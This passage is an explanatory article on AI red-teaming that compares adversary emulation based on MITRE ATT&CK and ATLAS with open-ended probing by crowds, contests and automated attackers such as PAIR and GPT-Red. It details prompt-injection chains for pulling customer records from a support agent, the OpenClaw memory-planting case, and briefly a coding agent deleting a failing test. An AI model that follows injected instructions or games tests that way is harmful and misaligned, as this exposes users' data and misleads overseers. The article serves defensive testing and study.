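# Adversary emulation and open-ended probing in AI red-teaming

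## What the two approaches are and where they came from

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. AI companies, governments and outside researchers red-team large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, in two main ways. In adversary emulation, testers reproduce the goals, resources and known methods of a specific attacker or type of attacker, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. In open-ended probing, testers choose their own methods and often decide what kind of failure to look for. The most common form of open-ended probing is the search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block.

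A team that emulates one attacker may miss whatever a different attacker would try, while open-ended probing may turn up failures that nobody would ever exploit. The disagreement over these approaches in AI continues a much older one.

### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US military in the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. By 2003, when the Defense Science Board reviewed red teams for the US Department of Defense in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the term had spread to devil's advocates and advisory panels. The review's task force also looked at teams that stand in for an enemy, and found that they worked in two ways.

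Some of these teams emulate an enemy, as the opposing forces at military training centers do when they fight with its presumed tactics and equipment. Other teams have wider latitude. The Defense Science Board task force's example of success was a Navy program from the early 1970s that looked for ways the Soviet Union might put American missile submarines at risk. Its analysts worked from physical principles, asking what technology and conditions at sea would allow, and set aside cultural differences and geopolitics. The task force also identified a typical failure of teams that play the enemy, which is to mirror their own side's thinking instead of capturing the enemy's.

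When red teams began testing computer networks, they still played named enemies at first. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. Using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet, the team got far enough into military networks to seriously degrade command and control. One of its leaders said afterwards that the team had done only about 30% of what it could have. Because the tools were ordinary, the result was alarming even to someone who thought little of the three countries' hackers. The Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command the following year.

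### Threat models, tactics and techniques

To copy an attacker, testers need what security specialists call a threat model, a written statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and which system they target. A bank's threat model might describe a gang that wants payment-card data, can buy malicious software but not write it, and targets the bank's payment network.

The best-known public resource for filling in the "what they can do" part is ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behavior kept by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to mock intrusions that MITRE staged on a live part of its own corporate network, where the attacking and defending teams needed a common way to describe what real intruders do. MITRE wrote the first version in 2013 and released it in May 2015,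 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the difference between why an intruder does something and how. For example, "persistence" is the tactic of keeping access after the computer restarts or someone changes a password. Techniques for this include scheduling a task that relaunches the malicious program and installing a new Windows service.

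MITRE fills the catalogue mainly from published reports of real intrusions. This keeps it realistic, but MITRE tends to add a method only after somebody has seen it and written about it. Strom and colleagues warn in their account of the catalogue's design that it is neither an exhaustive list of ways to attack software nor a checklist to work through. MITRE later built ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI systems that follows the same pattern of tactics, techniques and recorded cases.

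### What adversary emulation is

*Getting Started with ATT&CK*, MITRE's introductory guide (Strom, Schulz and Nickels, 2019), defines adversary emulation as a red-team engagement that mimics a known threat to an organization. The team uses threat intelligence, meaning collected knowledge of what particular attackers have done, to decide which actions to take. Strom, Schulz and Nickels say this distinguishes adversary emulation from penetration testing and other red-teaming.

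A short example is the *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan* by Korban, Miller and colleagues (2017). APT3 is the security industry's name for a China-based group that steals documents and industrial secrets from companies in aerospace, telecommunications and other fields. The plan divides the group's work into three phases:

1. Initial compromise. The group sends emails with malicious links or attachments to chosen people, and gains control of one computer inside the organization.
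2. Spread through the network. It looks for accounts with administrator rights, collects passwords, and moves quickly to other machines, with a preference for file and print servers.
3. Theft of data. It gathers Office documents, compresses and encrypts them, stores the archive on a staging machine and sends it out through a port that normally carries encrypted web traffic.

For each step, a team gets the matching ATT&CK techniques, along with tools that can imitate APT3's. It needs these substitutes because much of APT3's software is custom-made, but Korban and colleagues caution that the substitutes leave different traces from the originals.

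The first phase of the APT3 plan rests on several published reports of actual attacks. For the second, Korban and colleagues found almost no public reports of direct observation, so they inferred the group's conduct from what its tools can do and filled gaps with best guesses, which they set in italics. For the third, they found a single source, from 2012. MITRE explains in *Adversary Emulation Plans*, a page introducing the documents, that it wants testers to behave generally like a specific adversary, with some latitude in how they carry out each step. Emulation involved a good deal of educated guessing even for a group that investigators had followed for years, and anyone who wants to emulate a person using a chatbot to plan an attack will probably have to guess more.

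The purpose of a penetration test, by contrast, is to find vulnerabilities that some adversary might someday use, so that the organization can fix them, as Strom and colleagues explain in the 2017 report. The tester may use any method that works. In an emulation exercise, how the team pursues its objective matters more than whether it succeeds, because the exercise tests whether the defenders notice and stop a particular pattern of behavior. An emulation of APT3 could miss a serious vulnerability that a penetration test might find, because APT3 has never used it, but still show that nobody was monitoring the print servers.

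A related problem is that experienced testers tend to rely on favorite tools, so an exercise can end up measuring how well the defenses hold up against the red team rather than against a real attacker. Strom and colleagues suggest in their guide that a team compare the techniques its software can perform with those on record for a group it worries about, such as the Iranian group OilRig, and start with the techniques that appear in both.

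MITRE has since moved somewhat away from emulating whole attackers. Its *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) offers full plans for 11 named groups, but also "micro" plans that reproduce a single behavior many groups share, such as clearing a computer's logs. MITRE has not used the term "red-teaming" consistently. The 2019 guide treats emulation as one kind of red-teaming, whereas the paper on the catalogue's design treats the two as separate and reserves "red teaming" for exercises that apply an adversarial mindset without using known threat intelligence. The second usage is closer to what the term came to mean in AI.

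### How the word changed with language models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential project at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". They gave participants a few sample topics, advised them to be creative, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn, participants chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks, whose results ranged from offensive language to subtler kinds of unethical advice.

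This procedure takes little from the cybersecurity tradition of studying an enemy. Participants attack by typing, with no group to copy and no network to enter. Researchers had previously used crowdworkers in a similar way to draw offensive remarks out of chatbots, and "red-teaming" stuck as the name for this kind of work. After the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, CSET (2024), a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt. Attendees with a security background still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. A later post by CSET (2025) describes AI red-teaming as a practice in which every tester takes on the role of adversary, which means the role is no longer tied to a particular attacker.

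Several red-teaming terms come from prompting. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced the forbidden result. Prompt injection is a different attack, aimed at AI agents that read web pages, emails or files on someone's behalf. An outsider hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

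### Two choices, four kinds of test

The organizer of a red-teaming exercise makes two separate decisions. One is whether to fix the harmful goal in advance. The other is whether to fix the attacker's knowledge, tools, time and budget. Emulation and open-ended probing are therefore not just two ends of a single scale from tightly scripted to free.

In practice, the two can vary separately. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differ. One is how specifically the organizers name the harm, from "any harmful behavior" to a single field such as medicine. Another is the expertise required of testers, from none to a professional license. A third is resource limits, including time, which ranges from thirty minutes to two weeks. An organizer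 can set each of these independently, which gives four basic combinations.

| | Attacker's skills and resources fixed | Attacker's skills and resources free |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal fixed | Adversary emulation: steal documents using the methods of APT3 | Jailbreak hunt: obtain instructions for a nerve agent by any prompt that works |
| Harmful goal free | Testing in the role of a given kind of user: act as a teenager with a free account and report whatever goes wrong | Free exploration: make the AI behave badly, in any way |

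The Navy's submarine program belongs in the same category as the jailbreak hunt. Its analysts knew exactly what harm they were looking for, and they limited the means they considered more by what was physically possible than by a profile of the Soviet navy.

Real exercises do not always fit into one cell, because both choices are matters of degree and even a "free" attacker has particular skills and habits. Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise their crowdworkers had, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The attacks therefore largely reflected the skills and habits of a small group, and nobody had picked those skills to match a threat.

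The table also shows how a comparison can go wrong. Suppose a company runs an emulation exercise and a free exploration on the same model, and testers find twice as many serious failures in the exploration. The two tests differ in two ways, so the testers may have done better because they could pursue any harm or because they could use methods the emulated attacker lacked. The remedy would be different in each case, and the company could tell which explanation was right only by running a test from one of the other two cells.

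### Misuse and misaligned behavior

Which approach finds the failures that matter also depends on where the harm begins. In misuse, an AI system helps someone who wants to do damage, such as a person building a weapon or planning a cyberattack. Prompt injection also counts as misuse, although the victim is usually the system's own user. Misaligned behavior is behavior that the model's developers and users did not intend, and it can occur without an outside attacker. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test so that its work looks finished.

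For misuse, every part of a threat model can be filled in. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI than with the other means available to them. CSET points out that in cyberattacks, uplift depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and which network they target, and that testing the model alone cannot capture the effect of the network. A jailbreak by itself therefore shows little about uplift. One that took a specialist three weeks to find and yields only what a textbook would may matter less than a clumsy trick that any novice could repeat. This is a reason to specify which attacker the red team should imitate, but real attackers vary and adapt, and a team imitating a novice will not find what a well-funded laboratory would.

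A test for misaligned behavior may have no attacker to emulate. There is no criminal group whose record the tester can copy, and the user may have asked for something entirely innocent. CSET notes that some practitioners already think red-teaming need not involve emulating an adversary, because the term now covers safety testing as well as security testing. The tester can still specify the situation (the task, the tools, and how closely anyone is watching) and the kind of misconduct to look for. The tester could also treat the model itself as the adversary and write a threat model for it, but this would involve far more guesswork about goals and methods than emulating APT3 did.

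Participants told to make an AI behave badly are rewarded in the same way for extracting help with a crime and for provoking an insult that nobody requested. These two problems need separate answers because evidence about one may not apply to the other. A developer could fix every known jailbreak and still have learned very little about whether the model would mislead a user who had asked for nothing improper.

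## How a test that copies a known attacker is planned and run

To copy an attacker, a team needs a record of what such attackers do. The main public record for attacks on AI systems is MITRE ATLAS, the counterpart to ATT&CK. In an invented example, a team uses it to test a retailer's AI support agent, which reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a database and writes back. The team copies a fraud group that tries to get the customer records through prompt injection, by sending emails that contain instructions for the agent.

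### What ATLAS contains

MITRE and Microsoft began the catalogue in 2020 with help from other companies and academics, and it was renamed ATLAS in 2021. The release of May 27, 2026 has 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network toward an AI system acts much like any other intruder. The other two are new and concern the model itself. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to use or inspect the model, from sending it queries through a public interface to holding a full copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practice on.

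Microsoft's red team used both in a 2020 exercise against a company model that granted or refused requests for cloud computing resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The exercise is now an ATLAS case study, which documents the techniques used at each step of the attack.

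ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are defensive measures matched to the techniques they should stop. The totals in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide from the security training body EC-Council, show that the catalogue has grown quickly.

| | September 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | about 69 |
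| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

EC-Council describes the 57 case studies as a mixture of incidents and red-team demonstrations. That agrees with MITRE (2023), which bases ATLAS on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. CyberDefenders describes all the cases as real attacks on real systems, but its guide opens with the Microsoft exercise, in which nobody stole anything. Some cases are certainly real, including an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million. MITRE's release notes give one total for both kinds, so anyone who wants the proportion has to go through the cases one by one.

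ATLAS does give a partial answer for each technique. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded techniques by "maturity", meaning how strong the evidence is that somebody has used them:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

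Users of the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by these grades. A team copying a fraud group would naturally start with the realized ones. But the grade depends on what somebody has published, and is a poor guide to how hard or how common a technique is. A method that works well for criminals will stay at "demonstrated" as long as their victims don't notice or disclose it.

### From threat reports to a profile

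The retailer's team first collects intelligence about the attacker. It can use ATLAS to find methods for attacking the agent, but ATLAS has little on how fraud groups make their money. The team can find that in a newer MITRE catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3). Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) explain in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* that fraud involves behavior that ATT&CK doesn't cover, so F3 adds two tactics. *Positioning* is what a fraudster does after getting in to prepare the fraud, such as collecting or altering data. *Monetization* is turning stolen assets into usable money.

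The team needs to know how the group would make money from the retailer's customer list, because that determines which records the test should go after. If the group plans to pose as the retailer and ask customers for a payment, it needs both contact details and recent orders to make the request believable. A list of old email addresses would be worth much less to it.

The team still has no particular group to copy. ATT&CK has entries on named attackers. *AutoSUT* (2026), a study of how well such data support emulation, counts 172 active groups and 52 campaigns in the part that covers corporate networks. The four components of ATLAS that EC-Council describes include no equivalent. The team therefore has to assemble a plausible fraud group from cases involving different people, many of them researchers.

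Even named groups are less distinct than their names suggest. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a collection of 56 attacks reconstructed from published incident reports, takes its labels from those reports, where a label may refer to an actor, a campaign or a piece of malware. Its compilers merged two pairs of names because each pair referred to a single group, and they kept one attribution that was only tentative in the original report. This hardly matters to the retailer, which wants to know whether a certain type of attacker could succeed.

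Next the team writes the profile. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a draft taxonomy in November that classifies attacks on AI systems partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A working profile has to be more concrete, with a limit on what the testers may do for each assumption about the attacker. The retailer's might look like this:

| | Assumption about the fraud group | Consequence for the test |
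|---|---|---|
| Goal | Contact details and recent orders for as many customers as possible | A rude or absurd reply from the agent does not count as a success |
| Skill | Can adapt published methods but does no research of its own | The team leaves out techniques graded only as feasible |
| Money | A few hundred dollars | The team uses ordinary email accounts and commercial chatbots |
| Time | Two weeks | The team sends at most 50 emails |
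| Access | Can write to the agent as a customer and read its replies | The team sees neither the agent's instructions nor its code |

Most of these entries are guesses, and the team should mark them as guesses, as MITRE did in its plan for APT3. The profile is still useful, because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to change. If the group might have bought an employee's password, for example, the access row changes and the test starts inside the company's network.

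### Choosing and ordering the techniques

The team now looks for techniques that lead from the group's starting position to its goal. One ATLAS case study, *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, closely resembles the retailer's situation. Researchers at Zenity, a security company, emailed prompt injections to an AI customer service agent and got it to send back customer records. MITRE (2026) describes another case, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer targeted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer without constant supervision. They hid instructions in a web page, and when OpenClaw read the page, it ran a tool without asking the user. The resulting script added further instructions to the agent's future prompts, which let the researchers send it new commands from a remote server.

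The fraud group needs less than this, since it wants data and has no use for lasting control of the agent. Four published techniques would be enough:

| Tactic | ATLAS technique | What the team tries | Mitigations it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Search Victim-Owned Websites | Learning from the help pages what the agent can do | Publishing less technical detail |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Getting the agent to follow instructions contained in a customer's email | Guardrails; limits on the tools an agent may use on untrusted data |
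| Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Getting the agent to look up customers other than the sender | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Getting the agent to put those records in its reply | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tools |

The order matters because each step depends on the one before, but the plan also needs branches. If the agent ignores the instructions, the team might first try to discover what tools it has, a step ATLAS lists as a separate technique. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, the team might try to plant an instruction there that affects later customers. MITRE found OpenClaw vulnerable to this because it stored text from web pages in the same way as its user's commands, without trust levels or an expiry date.

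*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends chaining ATLAS techniques in this way and taking the surrounding steps, such as the abuse of stolen passwords, from ATT&CK. The surrounding steps matter because the fraud group does not care whether it gets the records through the AI agent. If tricking an employee into giving up a password is easier, a test confined to the agent will examine a route that the group would never take. Many of the ATLAS cases began as demonstrations that researchers invented, so the review is too generous when it says that with ATLAS, "threats are emulated, not invented".

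### Running the test and repeating it

Before sending anything, the team decides what will count as success and where it will stop. It can add fictitious customers to the database and count the attack as successful if any of their details reach an outside mailbox that the team controls, so real customers' data never has to leave the company. The team might also rule out planting lasting instructions in the live system and name a manager who can halt the test at any time.

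The team should send each kind of email more than once, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the agent follows the injected instructions in 30% of attempts, looks up another customer in half of those, and then puts the record in its reply in 40% of the cases that remain. The whole chain succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6% of attempts. The profile allows 50 emails, so if the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. Emails by the same author tend to fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance, but a group that reads the replies can learn from them, which raises it. The 6% figure means little without the profile's assumption about how many emails the attacker can send.

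For every attempt, the team records how far it got, what blocked it and whether anybody noticed. Blocking and noticing are separate results because either can happen without the other. A guardrail may stop an email without alerting anyone, so the attacker can keep trying. Or a log may record an improper database query while the reply still goes out. CyberDefenders asserts, without giving figures, that most security teams cannot see attacks on the model itself because nobody audits the prompts and tool calls.

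*APTInvestBench*, which tests AI systems that investigate intrusions, has a useful design for measuring this. It presents the same reconstructed attack under different observation conditions, so that researchers can score each of the attacker's actions under each condition. The retailer could do the same by giving its security staff the records of one attack twice, with and without the log of the agent's database queries. If they find the theft only with the log, the company needs to keep such a log.

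After the retailer fixes something, the team runs the chain again. Suppose a person now has to approve any reply that contains another customer's details, and the last step's success rate falls from 40% to 2%. The whole chain then works in 0.3% of attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 50 independent emails drops to about 14%. A better fix might be to let the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering, so that even a successful injection couldn't expose another customer's details. This is close to a mitigation on MITRE's list, which gives an agent the permissions of a single user. The second round should also include emails that use the same techniques in new wording, since a filter may recognize only the old wording.

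### MITRE's first scenario and Caldera

MITRE has begun to build ready-made versions of these tests through Secure AI, a project supported by banks, technology firms and other companies. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, listed emulation playbooks among the project's aims for that year, alongside expanding ATLAS and sharing incident reports. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported the first results in May. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organization's chatbot, which is close to the support-agent example. However, an attacker can do much less damage through a chatbot that can only talk than through an agent with access to a database.

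The scenario's code is a set of playbooks for Ansible, a program that configures computers automatically, so a tester can choose which language model to attack and leave the rest of the setup unchanged. MITRE planned to release the code publicly and then connect it, through new plugins, to Caldera, its tool for running sequences of attack techniques automatically. Cunningham and Dotter said this work would continue during 2026. They gave no success rates, so the scenario is evidence that MITRE can package such a test, but it is too early to tell what the test finds.

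This is MITRE's second attempt to bring AI attacks into Caldera. According to MITRE, the ATLAS team released two plugins in early 2023, Arsenal and Almanac, which added ATLAS techniques and profiles of adversaries who target AI systems. MITRE added most of its techniques for attacking agents well after that release.

### Automating emulation from threat reports

Writing an emulation plan by hand takes time, and many published reports already describe attacks in terms of ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques, so several groups have tried to automate parts of the work. Reading the reports seems to be the easier part to automate. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, used AI agents running on a ChatGPT model to extract attackers' tactics, techniques and targets from more than 300 scientific articles.

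Turning the extracted techniques into a running test is harder. A report may establish that a group stole passwords from a server but not mention which software the server ran or what else was on the network, and the attack will not run on a test system that lacks the right conditions. *AutoSUT* calls this the "environment semantics gap". The study examined threat data in a standard machine-readable format, including 20,048 recorded relationships in the corporate part of ATT&CK, such as which group used which technique. Only that part had enough documented campaigns to analyze what an emulation would have to deploy, as the mobile phone catalogue had three and the industrial control systems catalogue had eight.

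ATLAS was not among the five catalogues in the study, but the same problem probably affects it more. In the support-agent example, making the agent use its tools is harmless if the database returns only the sender's own orders but disastrous if it accepts any query, and the technique's name doesn't indicate which is the case. An automated system would also need the agent's instructions, permissions and memory, which published accounts of attacks on AI products often leave out because the company keeps them secret.

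Automation could also make the evidence look stronger than it is. One well-documented incident can yield dozens of slightly different tests, and a company that passes all of them may have shown only that it can stop that one attack. *APTInvestBench* groups all reconstructions of the same incident when it estimates uncertainty, and a company that generates its tests automatically should do the same.

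### Threats missing from the catalogue

The main weakness of this kind of test is that it relies on a catalogue of documented attacks, which lags behind new ones. Researchers have compared ATLAS with other sources and found gaps, some more serious than others.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, identified five attacks that ATLAS did not show:

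- *attribute inference*, which reveals private facts about people in the training data
- *property inference*, which reveals general features of that data
- *prompt stealing*, which reconstructs someone's prompt from the model's output
- *adversarial fine-tuning*, which retrains a model to weaken its safeguards
- *Rowhammer*, which corrupts a model by disturbing the computer memory that holds it

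Whether these gaps matter depends on the threat model. The fraud group would have little use for any of the missing techniques, because it can only send emails and wants customer records that are not in the training data. But the lack of adversarial fine-tuning would be a serious gap for a team that studies people who download a model and strip out its safeguards.

Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and 55 from scientific papers. They reported that several went beyond ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and the leakage of data that a model has memorized. Yet Kiribuchi and colleagues match both model theft and data extraction with existing ATLAS techniques. The two groups seem to be using different levels of detail, since ATLAS may include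 the general technique but not the particular variant. The variant can be decisive for emulation because some may require the resources of a research laboratory, while others may take only an afternoon.

In a third comparison, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the network equipment company Cisco, gave ATLAS a "No" for its coverage of harmful content, of attacks that combine text with images or sound, and of systems with several agents or tools. It gave Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on every line. The verdict on tools is hard to accept, because three months earlier MITRE had added more than a dozen techniques to ATLAS, most of them for attacking agents, including the one for extracting data through an agent's tools. The report's objection that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and is not forward-looking is more persuasive.

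That objection applies less to ATLAS than to ATT&CK, because ATLAS accepts methods that have worked only in a laboratory and can therefore list an attack before any criminal has tried it. But a team that copies such an entry is copying a researcher, whose skills and motives may be very different from those of a fraud group.

MITRE has responded mainly by working faster. Its earlier updates were irregular, with none between March and October 2024. Cunningham and Dotter reported that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and had published its first "rapid response report" on a new threat. The OpenClaw investigation gives an idea of the pace. It covered four cases dated from January 25 to February 3, 2026, and MITRE published it on February 9, with seven new techniques. Besides the HiddenLayer demonstration, the cases were:

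- hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that a researcher found exposed on the internet, complete with passwords for connected services
- a malicious add-on that researchers placed in a public registry, which registered more than 4,000 downloads within an hour
- a link that could take over the user's computer with one click

A delay of six to fifteen days is short for a catalogue, but researchers found or staged all four cases, and researchers usually want to publish. A fraud group that finds an email that works has good reason to keep it secret. MITRE has also tried to collect such cases through a website for reporting AI incidents, announced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), but the site depends on victims who notice the attack and are willing to report it.

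According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI. It also added an entry on a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into Mexican government systems.

Faster updates will not help with failures that involve no attacker, such as when the retailer's agent picks the wrong record and sends one customer's order history to another customer with the same name.

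## How open-ended probing is done and what it has found

A tester who could try anything might have found the retailer's mix-up by accident, for instance by placing orders under a common name. Open-ended probing depends on many such attempts, and its forms differ mainly in who or what makes the attempts. In most of the exercises described here, the organizers name the harmful goal and leave the method open. Exercises that also leave the goal open, such as free exploration of live agents, are more relevant to misaligned behavior.

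### Crowds, contests, bounties and expert teams

The simplest way to get many attempts is to pay a crowd, as Anthropic did with 324 crowdworkers in 2022. OpenAI started with outside experts, whom it invited to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes those first efforts as mostly manual.

Some open-ended probing is done through competitions, which pay contestants for results. Several of the largest have run on the Arena, a website that the security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. Contestants there attack AI models in simulated settings for prize money, some of which comes from the companies that make the models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer. This is a good argument for letting anyone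 enter, since few companies would have thought of hiring him.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI opened one for the safety risks of AI agents in March 2026, according to Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026). Ticong's *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026) reported in November that the company had raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000.

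Small expert teams usually look for universal jailbreaks. The best-documented team is at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Davies (2025), a member of the team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that it has worked with most of the leading AI companies. OpenAI credits AISI with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to change its products or retrain the classifiers that screen conversations.

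### An automated loop, step by step

Programs can make far more tries than people. A well-known early method is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses one language model to attack another, and usually a third to keep score:

1. The tester gives the attacker model a forbidden goal and asks it to write a prompt that will make the target model comply.
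2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge model reads the prompt and the answer, and rates from 1 to 10 how fully the answer achieves the goal.
4. The attacker sees the answer and the score, considers why the attempt fell short, and writes a new prompt. If the target refused because the request sounded dangerous, the attacker might give it a more innocent purpose.
5. The loop repeats until the judge gives the top score or the tries run out.

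The tester only needs to be able to send messages to the target, so an outsider can run the loop against a commercial chatbot. The loop's weak point is the judge. If the judge scores confident nonsense as a working recipe, the loop will get better at producing nonsense, because the attacker keeps whatever raises the score.

Later methods search more widely. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which writes several revisions of each prompt and drops those the judge scores poorly. Attacking a single task this way can take hundreds of runs.

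Attackers seem to succeed far more often when they can adapt to the model's replies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) describes two tests of the company's model Beam. In fixed scenarios that put the model at a point where it could take an unsafe action, Beam never complied. When another AI pursued a harmful goal over as many as 15 turns, adapting to Beam's replies, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate rose from 0.6% in the first test to 52.7% in the second. Adaptation probably does not explain the whole difference, because the second test also used different scenarios and counted a single step toward the harmful goal as a failure even if the model later refused.

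OpenAI has trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. Under its threat model, GPT-Red could alter only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, and it earned nothing for an attack that broke these limits. It could choose any method within them, which puts the approach partway between open-ended probing and emulation. GPT-Red was also sometimes told how likely the defender was to produce each word, which many real attackers would not know.

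OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the system it describes found a working attack on the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier Gray Swan contest, compared with 13% for human testers. The humans may have had less opportunity, since GPT-5.1 was added to the contest late and contestants divided their time among 13 models. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

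OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind a user types into the chat. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several of its own tests of indirect injections, which arrive in material an agent reads. But Sol did hardly any better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on a separate benchmark of indirect injections reported in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. When a company trains and tests a model with the same in-house attacker, the results may mainly measure how well the model has learned the patterns in that attacker's attacks.

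### Rewarding variety

An automated attacker rewarded only for success gains little by looking for a second method once one works. Researchers call the resulting repetition mode collapse. He et al. tested whether it matters by running two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the number of attacks each program collected.

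| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before retraining | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Success rate of the strongest unfamiliar attack after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The program that appeared twice as good at attacking produced the weaker defense. The last row covers only 40 tasks, so the gap is 19 tasks against 11. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The gap could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

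Their explanation is that many of the attacks were rewordings of a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs had some protection against repetition, but it measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

One remedy is MAP-Elites, a technique from evolutionary computing that keeps a grid in which each cell holds the best example found so far of one type of attack. A new attack only has to beat the one in its own cell, so the search keeps a mediocre attack of a new type but discards a variant of a good one that doesn't improve on it. A search built on this technique has the highest success rates against recent defenses, according to He and colleagues, so variety need not lower the success rate.

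The PIPETTE system breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and gives the attacker a bonus when a new success can't be explained by components already found. After agents were retrained with PIPETTE, prewritten attacks worked on them less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers able to revise their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the agent is retrained, so these results alone do not show how much the bonus contributed.

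### The Gray Swan competitions

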